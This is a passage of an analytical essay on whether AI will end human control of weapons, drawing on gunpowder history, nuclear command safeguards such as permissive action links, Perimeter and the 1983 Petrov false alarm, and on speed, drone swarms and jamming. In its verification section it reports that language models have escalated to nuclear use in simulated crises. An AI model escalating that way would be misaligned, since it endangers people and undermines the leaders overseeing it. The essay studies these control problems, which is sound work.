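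The number three is arbitrary, since writers count revolutions differently. Payne, who defines strategy by the human minds that make it, counts AI as only the second. King (2023), in *AI At War*, describes a widespread belief that AI will transform war as gunpowder, tanks, aircraft and the atomic bomb did, which would make it the fifth. Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle*, observe that commentators in every generation since the 1820s have expected some new technology to make war unrecognisable. Early candidates included a steam-powered machine gun that was supposed to "render all valour useless". Payne told the Carnegie Council that there is always a revolution happening in strategic studies, since people have "a book to sell or a career to make". Past exaggerated forecasts don't prove the current one wrong, but they are a good reason to ask exactly what AI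 is supposed to change.

### A revolution that took centuries

Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder by the ninth century. Europeans were using guns by the 1320s, but England kept archers in its militia into the 1590s.

Before gunpowder, muscle powered most weapons, with its energy sometimes stored in a bent bow or a raised counterweight. A strong archer could give an arrow somewhat more than 100 joules of energy. A heavy musket gave its ball at least ten times as much, regardless of the musketeer's strength. Good archers practised from boyhood, whereas a recruit could learn to load and fire a musket in weeks.

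The historian Michael Roberts proposed the idea of a "military revolution" in a lecture in Belfast in 1955. He dated it to the century after 1560 and attributed it largely to drill. Muskets were slow and inaccurate, so Dutch and Swedish commanders arranged musketeers in thin lines, with one rank firing while the others reloaded. This required soldiers who moved on command and more officers to lead them. Disciplined armies could fight more ambitious campaigns. As armies grew, governments had to raise taxes and hire officials to support them.

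Geoffrey Parker, who began revising the theory in the 1970s, gave more weight to fortresses. Cannon could knock down tall medieval walls, so Italian engineers built low, thick ones with angled bastions that let defenders fire along every approach. Taking such a fortress could occupy a large army for months. Parker estimated that the forces of the main European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710. He also thought the new methods helped Europeans conquer territory overseas.

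Critics have attacked nearly every part of this account. Jeremy Black places the larger changes after 1660 and argues that stronger governments made bigger armies possible more than bigger armies made governments stronger. J. C. Sharman doubts the claims about Europeans overseas, because they mostly fought there in small forces that were little like the armies Roberts and Parker described. Clifford Rogers, co-author of the 2026 article on military education, prefers a series of shorter revolutions, beginning with the infantry of the fourteenth century, before guns mattered much on the battlefield.

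Historians disagree about when the revolution in warfare associated with gunpowder happened and how much of it gunpowder caused. They agree more widely that heavy guns and modern forts favoured rulers who could pay for them over nobles and towns that could not. Handguns were cheap by comparison and spread widely. The signatories of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons expected AI weapons to be cheap and widespread too, but a weapon that depended on scarce chips and the best models might favour rich states, as cannon did.

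### Who chose the target of a musket volley?

Firearms changed who could use force, since an army of briefly trained recruits could now defeat horsemen who had trained all their lives. People still decided when to fire, but they did not pick out individual targets. Soldiers in a line pointed their muskets at the enemy's line and fired when an officer gave the order, and chance largely determined who died.

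If human control requires a person to choose each target, musket volleys had already weakened it by 1600. But commanders had probably gained control, because drilled soldiers held their fire until ordered to shoot. The officer chose the enemy unit and the moment, could see whom he was firing at, and could withhold the order if the enemy threw down their weapons.

| Weapon | What settles who is hit | Time from the last human act to the hit |
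|---|---|---|
| Longbow at close range | The archer's aim | About a second |
| Musket volley | The officer's choice of enemy unit, then chance | About a second or less |
| Buried mine | Who happens to step on it | Minutes to decades |
| Loitering munition searching for people | Software, within limits of area and time | Minutes to hours |

The mine is also a product of gunpowder. A muscle-powered weapon usually needs someone to supply the force shortly before it strikes, but buried powder can lie in place until a small movement sets it off. Ming dynasty military writers described buried mines that their victims triggered. Gunpowder therefore made it easier to kill with no attacker present, although armies used most of it in guns that people fired.

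Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, places mines far from autonomous AI weapons on a three-level scale. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he calls an explosive with a tripwire "automatic" because it responds mechanically to one input. An "automated" system runs through several programmed steps, and an "autonomous" one has some latitude to pursue a goal within constraints.

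### Banning the crossbow and giving up the gun

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of Church leaders under Pope Innocent II, forbade the use of crossbows and ordinary bows against Christians. Some historians suspect that the ban was aimed at shooting contests, since the council also condemned tournaments. Rulers went on hiring crossbowmen. Richard I of England relied on them, and he died of a crossbow wound in 1199.

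A king who obeyed the Church's ban on crossbows would have been at a disadvantage against one who did not, and the Church had little power to enforce it. The ban also still let Christians shoot at non-Christians, so armies had a lawful reason to keep making crossbows and training men to use them. This made it easy to turn the weapons on other Christians later.

Japan seems a more hopeful example. Portuguese traders brought handguns there in 1543, and within a few decades rival warlords fielded thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to a few licensed centres. Production fell, and the warrior class returned to the sword until American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin attributed this partly to the warriors' dislike of a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, and partly to the difficulty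 of invading Japan. He concluded that a society can choose to give up a technology.

Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. Conrad Totman argued that the country needed fewer guns simply because it had stopped fighting wars. David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns, mainly to protect their crops from animals. The government controlled firearms but did not abolish them, and domains kept their armouries.

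The Tokugawa limited guns after defeating their rivals, when no foreign army was threatening them. Japan rearmed quickly once Western warships restored outside competition. Neither case shows that rivals can agree to give up a useful weapon while they remain rivals. This supports the premise that military competition drives adoption, but only weakly, because neither case involved a negotiated treaty with inspections, as later nuclear agreements did.

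### What the Pentagon's longbow leaves out

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told troops on 30 September 2026 that an "autonomous and robotic revolution" had enormous implications for how armed forces equip and organise themselves. Hegseth drew a historical parallel of his own by naming the team preparing the planned command "Project Agincourt", after the English victory over France in 1415. In the same speech he announced a study of future warfare with Elon Musk, who had signed both open letters, as one of its directors.

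Hegseth said an outnumbered English army had used "a new technology — the longbow" to beat the French in their "legacy armor", and compared this with cheap drones defeating expensive weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, pointed out that Hegseth did not mention France's eventual victory in the war.

English armies had already been using the longbow in large numbers for about 80 years by the time of Agincourt, where deep mud did much to help them. The French adapted. At Patay in 1429 their cavalry reached the English archers before the archers had finished preparing their position, and in 1453 French cannon won the last major battle of the Hundred Years' War, at Castillon. A cheap weapon gave one side an advantage until the other learned to counter it. Hegseth came closer to this history elsewhere in the speech,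 when he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars.

The longbow is also an awkward model for autonomous drones because, although the bow was cheap, archers took years to train and England could not replace them quickly. The musket would have been a better comparison, since much of the appeal of an autonomous drone is that it needs no skilled pilot.

Hegseth was talking about cost and adaptation, and his example doesn't settle the question of control, because a human archer shot every arrow. A more relevant episode in the battle came when Henry V, fearing a new attack, ordered his men to kill their French prisoners. According to chroniclers, many of the captors balked, partly because they would lose the ransoms, and Henry had to send a squad of archers to do it. The soldiers' reluctance was a weak check, since the killing went ahead, but there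 would have been no such check if machines had been guarding the prisoners.

### The comparison with electricity

Horowitz thinks AI does not belong in a series of weapons. He calls it "the ultimate enabler", closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Armed forces can use it to steer drones, label objects in video or help a headquarters plan. How they adopt it matters more than who invents it. Britain, for example, built the first aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies changed naval war by using carriers as floating airfields.

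In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) worked out what this view implies. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, spreads into many uses and gains much of its value from other inventions that develop around it. Ding and Dafoe predict that such a technology will affect armies broadly, slowly and partly through the civilian economy, and they tested this against the history of electricity. French forces used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and the first practical industrial dynamos appeared in the same decade. But radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, had its major effect only in the 1940s. Russia was good at electric mines, yet it had few electrical firms or technicians, and poor communications contributed heavily to its defeat at Tannenberg in 1914.

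A technology's effects through the economy can matter more than any weapon. According to CNAS (2021), Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. In OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) likewise expect AI's most significant effects to come through the main functions of statecraft, such as deterrence and a state's ability to understand its surroundings. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, takes this to mean that autonomous weapons will matter less than changes in the foundations of national power. OpenAI sells general-purpose models, so its staff could be expected to see AI this way, but Horowitz held a similar view eight years earlier. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that it is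 a category error for arms control to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

The comparison with electricity looks less secure on timing. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect may not arrive until around the 2050s, though they noted evidence that newer technologies take effect sooner. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz said that AI could be in every military system within a decade. His 2018 analysis covered only AI built for single tasks, because he expected such systems to matter most over the following 20 years. That limit is now hard to defend because general models can carry out long tasks.

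Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, the weapons it makes possible could still end human control. The combustion engine is also general-purpose, and it made the tank possible. The open letters were about autonomous weapons, while Horowitz was writing about the technology behind them, so both could be right. Ding and Dafoe concede that autonomy distinguishes some AI systems from electricity, but they do not examine how autonomy affects command.

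Electricity shifted control of military force from some people to others. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet had "director firing", which let one person fire all of a ship's main guns with a single trigger. The decision to fire moved from gun crews to somebody higher up. Radio similarly took control from captains, who had been masters of their ships once out of sight of land. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority.

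AI could have the same effect, for example by letting a headquarters direct drones that a platoon used to fly. It could also leave the decision to software. In the 2026 interview, Horowitz was fairly relaxed about autonomous aircraft that fly missions people have given them. He worried more about a commander who lets an algorithm match targets, sensors and weapons across a whole theatre of war, because the algorithm would then replace human judgment.

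### How far the gunpowder parallel goes

The history of gunpowder supports the parts of the slogan about cost and spread. A weapon that needs less skill can change who is able to fight, who wins and eventually how states are organised. This history also suggests that the effects depend on drill, taxation and fortification as much as on the weapon, and that early observers will misjudge them. Around 1900, the military analyst Jan Bloch correctly predicted that modern firepower and trenches would prevent decisive battles. He also thought, as Ferguson and Rogers recount, that states would therefore give up war and that no nation could endure such fighting for more than a few months, but the First World War lasted more than four years.

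The parallel gives much less support to the claim that human control will end. Gunpowder replaced muscle power in weapons, but for most of its history a person still had to decide when to fire. This does not show that people will keep control of AI weapons, because armies using muskets had no other way to make that decision. An officer had to judge whether enemy soldiers were trying to surrender, and no improvement to the musket could have changed that. An army can now try to give that judgment to software, and the history of the gun offers no real precedent for doing so.

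## How did people keep control of nuclear weapons, and does that carry over to AI?

Unlike armies with muskets, governments with nuclear weapons have for decades been able to let a machine decide when to fire. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the political scientist Peter Feaver told a US Senate committee that engineers could long ago have built a command system with no people in the launch sequence, but that every generation of leaders had thought this extremely foolish. Payne believes nuclear weapons changed strategy less than AI will, but they are still the best historical case of people keeping control of a weapon they could have automated.

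### Always and never

Feaver calls the central problem of nuclear command the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thought he could disable them would have a strong reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization, because one detonation could start a nuclear war. Measures that help with one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, giving many officers the power to fire makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also means that one confused officer can start a war.

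To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose that in a crisis each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing without a valid order and a 1 in 50 chance of failing to fire when ordered.

| Who can fire | Chance of firing without a valid order | Chance of failing to fire when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two officers, who must both act | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 25 |
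| Two officers, either of whom can act alone | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Requiring two officers to act instead of one makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely, but doubles the chance that a valid order is not carried out. These figures hold only if the two officers make mistakes independently. If both believe the same false report, the second officer adds almost no protection.

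Feaver sees no permanent solution, because the right balance changes with technology and with the threats a country faces.

### Locks, keys and orders given in advance

By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and visiting members of Congress found some of them loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. According to a summary from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, developed a coded lock called a permissive action link. It blocks the firing mechanism until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue crew with the weapon could not use it. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President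 Kennedy decided to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier. The US Navy never put these code locks on its submarine missiles, partly because a submarine might be out of contact when it needed the code. Until the 1990s, a submarine's crew could physically launch its missiles without a code from shore.

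Feaver ranks the people who follow the rules first, the rules about who holds the codes second, and the locks third. Subordinates find ways around controls that make their jobs difficult, and the superiors who imposed the controls may never find out. According to one widely repeated account, which the Air Force has denied, officers responsible for American land-based missiles kept the launch code at eight zeros for years so that it would not slow them down.

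Two-person rules guard against a single disloyal or unstable officer. In *Loose Cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020) recalls that during the Cold War the Pentagon ordered him and a crewmate, in an underground launch centre in Montana, to prepare to fire dozens of missiles. Both officers in such a centre must turn their keys at nearly the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second centre must also send a launch command, so a launch takes four people.

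An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and in almost every nuclear-armed state the authority appears to rest with a single head of state, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020). Human control of nuclear weapons has therefore meant control by very few people, and perhaps by only one when the decision is whether to launch.

That person might be dead or out of reach when the order is needed. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult him. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes such advance delegation as authorising military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". The ICRC describes the user of an autonomous weapon in much the same way. But Eisenhower was delegating to officers, who could ask themselves whether he would still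 want the weapons used. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability if they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

Launch on warning is a faster response to the same fear of a surprise attack. A government fires its own missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the attack lands. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, explained that the United States built the ability to respond before an attack could destroy most of its nuclear forces and their command system, and even kill the president. He argued that an option to respond later would make everyone safer, while Blair wanted to remove launch on warning from the president's options.

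Under launch on warning, a president still makes the decision, but she may have less than ten minutes to decide after officers have assessed the warning and briefed her. She cannot check the sensors herself, so her approval could add little to their readings. Feaver thinks the best reforms are those that give leaders and their advisers more time.

### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union probably came closest to leaving a nuclear launch to a machine. Its leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow could kill them before they gave any order, so Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, which many Western writers call "Dead Hand". Reason magazine's *Defense* described it as a "doomsday machine" that could launch missiles automatically if an American attack incapacitated the high command.

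Most accounts describe Perimeter as less automated than that. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the system would contact the General Staff if it detected signs of a nuclear attack. If it got no reply, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Researchers disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

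Former Soviet officers have said that a leader first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes and ground tremors, and the system would check whether the General Staff was still in contact. If contact was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to fire the broadcasting rockets. The former officers also recalled that Soviet leaders considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Much of this account rests on memory, and no outsider has inspected the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

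On this evidence, Perimeter was built to detect an attack and transmit an order automatically, but people probably still had to decide whether to retaliate before the order was sent. It may also have made a hasty launch less likely, because a Soviet leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

### The false alarm of September 1983

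Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring Oko, a new satellite system that looked for the heat of missiles rising from American bases. Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. An alarm sounded, and the computer reported a missile launch, rating the warning highly reliable. Over the next few minutes it reported four more launches.

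Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he had no authority to launch anything. He phoned them and said the system was malfunctioning.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five. As an engineer who knew the Oko warning system well, he also thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Ground radars had picked up nothing, although they could not have detected missiles still below the horizon. Petrov said he had been far from certain. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

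Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was sound. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 100. Suppose also that only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, whereas false alarms always looked like this one. A warning like this would then be 5,000 times as likely to be a false alarm as a real attack. The computer rated its signal without factoring in how rare attacks were or what a real one would look like.

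In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, treat the Petrov episode as proof that human control can prevent nuclear war. They describe Petrov's report as an act of disobedience and ask whether a military AI system could permit such an act. It is less clear that he prevented a war. His superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, and Soviet leaders might not have launched on the satellite warning alone.

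Petrov got the answer right because he used information that the satellites did not provide, including his doubts about them. A programmer could write his rule about five missiles into software, so the episode doesn't show that only a human could have done so.

His rule would also have failed in November 1979, when computers at the US air-defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. The officers on duty discovered the mistake by checking the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles. The two alarms are good evidence for having an independent check and enough time to carry it out, but weaker evidence for relying on one officer's intuition.

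Alarms that ended well are also hard to learn from. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", which the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, quotes in its study of launch decisions. People can read the same false alarm as evidence that the safeguards catch errors or that they nearly failed. Petrov believed that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack.

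AI could make Petrov's role harder to fill. Engineers would have to train a missile-warning system largely on simulated attacks, because nobody has a large set of real ones. An officer who had seen the system give correct answers for years might also trust it more than Petrov trusted Oko.

### What inspectors could count and measure

Each government managed its own locks and launch crews, but from 1972 the superpowers also limited their weapons by treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of that year restricted defences against missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack first. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.

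Each side checked the other's compliance by photographing bases from satellites, exchanging data and sending inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz describe a difficult case under the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked alike from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Because nuclear warheads give off neutrons, inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector, without dismantling them.

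These treaties limited the number and type of weapons but did not require a person to decide on a launch. No inspector ever checked whether there were officers in Perimeter's bunker. The treaties may have helped indirectly, since a government that is less afraid of a surprise attack has less reason to launch in a hurry. But each government kept people in its launch sequence for its own reasons, without proof that the other was doing the same.

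Even the limits on the number of weapons depended on political relations. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the size of the American and Russian arsenals.

### Private, digital and fast-changing

In a 2023 article, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison compared controlling nuclear weapons with controlling AI. Fujimoto and Benz summarise three differences the article describes: governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI; nuclear weapons are physical and need large facilities, while AI is digital; and nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI changes so quickly that the technology may have moved on before negotiators finish.

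The first difference matters less for weapons than for AI in general. A company may develop the model, but an army still decides whether to put it in a munition and what the munition may attack. The army can be held to a rule about how it uses the model even if nobody can control the company's research.

The ease of copying software is a more serious obstacle. A permissive action link stops a thief from using a stolen warhead, but someone who steals a targeting program can copy it onto thousands of drones. The largest AI models need big data centres, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries could monitor the computing power used for military AI as they once monitored nuclear facilities, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Such monitoring would help little with image-recognition software small enough to run on a drone.

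AI changes so quickly that limits on its capability are hard to write. If two governments spent three years agreeing on how accurate a targeting program could be, the figure would mean little by the time they signed. A rule that a person must authorise each attack does not go out of date in this way, because it applies however good the software becomes. However, an outsider can hardly check whether anybody is obeying it.

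Fujimoto and Benz consider verification the main gap. Nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that experts from either side can test against an objective standard. No comparable examination can predict whether an AI system will do something catastrophic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network produces its answers, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz add that language models have sometimes escalated to nuclear use in simulated crises, and that no inspector could rule this out in advance for a model advising a real government.

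Suppose two countries agreed that their loitering munitions must wait for an operator's approval before every dive. An inspector could count, weigh and X-ray the munitions without learning whether they complied, because the same munition can work with or without approval. Even if the inspector read the code and found that it required approval, the owner could change it the next day with a software update, whereas the Soviet Union could not have changed the number of warheads on its SS-20 missiles remotely.

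Governments have faced a similar problem with biological weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because much of the research serves both medicine and weapons. They think military AI may be even harder to verify.

Rivals may still have a shared interest in restraint. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist that its adversary keep people in control of its weapons. A country could do so without trusting those people, as long as it thought a fully autonomous force, pursuing military objectives without compassion, would be more dangerous. This has some precedent. In 1962 an American official described permissive action links in a public speech, hoping that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks to its own weapons.

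This interest is strongest when one side's mistake could destroy both. An accidental Soviet missile launch would have killed Americans, and the response would probably have killed many Soviet citizens. But when an enemy drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, the side under attack may have little reason to care whether a person approved the strike, and may even benefit because the enemy wasted a drone. The argument therefore carries over to AI systems that could start or spread a war, but much less well to ordinary battlefield weapons.

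Nuclear states could also wait before retaliating. A government with missile submarines hidden at sea can still strike back hours or days after an attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems when they are confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. The captain of a ship under missile attack, however, may lose the ship by waiting.

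AI could weaken this confidence even if it is kept out of the launch system. The article describes how drones, undersea sensors and software that combines their data might track mobile missile launchers and submarines that were once hard to find. A government that feared losing them might adopt a policy of launch on warning or delegate the authority to launch in advance.

The always/never dilemma applies to autonomous weapons too, but armies are likely to strike a different balance. A munition that needs an operator's approval is a little like a warhead with a permissive action link, since neither works until the right message arrives. Jamming the radio link would therefore make the munition useless. Nuclear powers have accepted some risk that their weapons will fail when needed, because a single unauthorised detonation could be catastrophic. An army that was losing ground might accept an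 occasional wrong strike to keep its munitions working.

### Promises about the launch decision

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This extended the commitment to China, but only as a political statement with no means of verification. It was also narrower than the American promise, because it covered the decision but not the information a leader would base it on.

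In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. It called for human control and oversight of those systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

A defence act of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill prohibited the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023. The committee took most of its text on AI from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack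 Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) lists the nuclear ban first among the bill's prohibitions on AI.

The House of Representatives passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers, but their announcement did not list which clauses had survived. Both chambers must pass the negotiated text, and the president must sign it, before it becomes law.

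The word "detonation" in the Senate draft could matter for weapons without a crew. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, and in October 2025 he announced a test of it. In theory such a vehicle could wait near an enemy's coast for years. A person might order it to sea, which would satisfy a promise about launch decisions, but leave software to decide what it did there. American officials chose differently for their new B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear forces, said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

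Under the Senate committee's draft, software could assess a warning, choose the targets and recommend a strike, provided that a person then decided whether to launch. A president with only a few minutes to respond might see little except what the software had prepared. The draft did not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill a few days earlier.

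## Do speed, jamming and numbers force people out of the decision to fire?

A president may have less than ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, and a warship's crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Armies also face raids by more drones than their operators can watch, and jamming that cuts the link between an operator and a weapon. Adams and others expect these pressures to push people out of the decision to fire, whatever official policy requires. The pressures most directly affect whether a person still chooses each target. Whether anyone still controls the course of the war depends more on what happens when two automated forces fight each other.

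### Eighty-three seconds or twenty-eight

A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon for most of its flight. A radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. The missile then arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds if it flies at 900 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's own interceptor flies at 900 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 3 km out. The crew must then fire within 70 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or within 21 seconds of detecting the faster one. If the radar takes ten seconds to confirm that the object is real and work out its course, the officer has 60 seconds to decide for the slower missile and 11 for the faster one.

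Most captains would also want time for a second shot. If the crew allows five seconds to see whether the first shot has hit, it must fire that shot within 59 seconds against the slower missile and within 4 seconds against the faster one. An officer facing the slower missile can check whether an airliner is due on that bearing and still fire twice. The radar needs more than 4 seconds to finish its work, so an officer who waits for it gives up the second shot against the faster missile.

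The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in the Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. Trained crews probably recognise familiar patterns faster than that, but 11 seconds is little time to assess an unfamiliar one. Sharkey accepts that speed is why some defences already work automatically, including Israel's Iron Dome and the German Mantis gun, which shoots down mortar shells.

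Ukrainian gun crews face the same problem on land. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that dive on a target and explode. Some now have jet engines. According to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026), faster drones can cut the crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The minute is a typical case and the six seconds a worst case, but six seconds is hardly enough time to ask anyone whether an aircraft is friendly.

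In missile defence, speed often does stop people from choosing the individual target. But the time available depends on how far away the defenders can see. If an aircraft's radar spots the same fast missile at 200 km, the ship has 222 seconds, so a navy can gain time by improving its sensors as well as by removing people from the decision. The officer who switches a gun to automatic has also made a decision, perhaps with hours to think about it. She can foresee fairly well what the gun will shoot far out at sea, where almost anything that flies straight at a warship at 900 metres a second is a missile, but not near a busy airport with a gun that also fires at slower objects.

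### Forty drones in two minutes

Large numbers of drones shorten the time for each decision even when the drones are slow. If forty arrive within two minutes, one operator has three seconds for each. If she needs 15 seconds to look at the image, compare the position with those of friendly aircraft, and approve, she can properly check only eight, and the other 32 get through.

Five operators could check all forty drones, so at this scale the army's main problem is staffing. Four hundred drones would take fifty operators and a way to keep them from picking the same drone. An attacker can probably add cheap drones faster than a defender can train operators.

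The operator could also approve fire on the whole raid at once, ordering the guns to engage everything approaching from the north-east. That may be sensible if nothing else is flying there. But she has not chosen any individual target, and if one of the forty is a friendly drone coming home, her approval covers it too.

Two professors at the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras, expect officers to resort to such shortcuts throughout high-intensity war. They argue that a team of people and machines will not necessarily beat either alone when one is far slower than the other. American forces assume that it will, because each has abilities the other lacks. Sensors and weapons generate requests for decisions faster than people can answer them. While a request waits, its target moves, so each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date.

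An overloaded officer could ask for help, but her colleagues are overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras think she will improvise instead. She may bundle many recommendations into one approval or accept them without the required checks. She may also change the software's settings without permission, for example so that it shows her less information or handles more decisions by itself. They compare her to a character in an American television comedy who can't keep up on a chocolate-wrapping line and hides the unwrapped sweets in her hat. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and speeds up the belt.

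The army would then believe that a person controls each strike when software largely does. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable. They argue from psychology and analogy, without measurements from a real or simulated battle. Much also depends on who sets the pace of the fighting. A defender cannot slow an incoming raid, but an attacking commander can usually limit how many targets her staff take on each day, though she will miss some as a result. When people have too many strikes to approve properly, that is a reason to automate approval, but it is equally a reason to send them fewer targets at a time.

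### When the link goes dead

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it using video that the drone sends by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Near the target, the drone is usually close to the enemy's jammers and far from its own pilot, and hills or buildings may block the signal as it descends. Once the link fails, the drone must either abort the attack or complete it without the pilot's control.

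Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts 60 of them off from their operators. If those 60 abort, only 40 attacks go ahead. If they continue without an operator, and seven in ten hit something the operator would have chosen, the army gains 42 useful strikes, while the other 18 drones miss or hit something else. The harm those 18 do depends on whether they come down in a field or a street.

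A drone can complete an attack without its operator's control in two ways, which differ in who chooses the target. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a vehicle on her screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. If the drone is 500 metres from the target when it locks on and flies at 25 metres a second, it steers itself for 20 seconds towards a target that a person chose. If the link fails before she has selected a target, the drone can attack only by searching for one itself. Terminal guidance recovers many of the strikes that jamming would otherwise prevent, so it reduces armies' need for drones that search, at least until jammers can cut the link before the drone is close enough to lock on.

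Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. A radio jammer cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot can keep control until impact. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. These drawbacks make human control harder under jamming, but not impossible.

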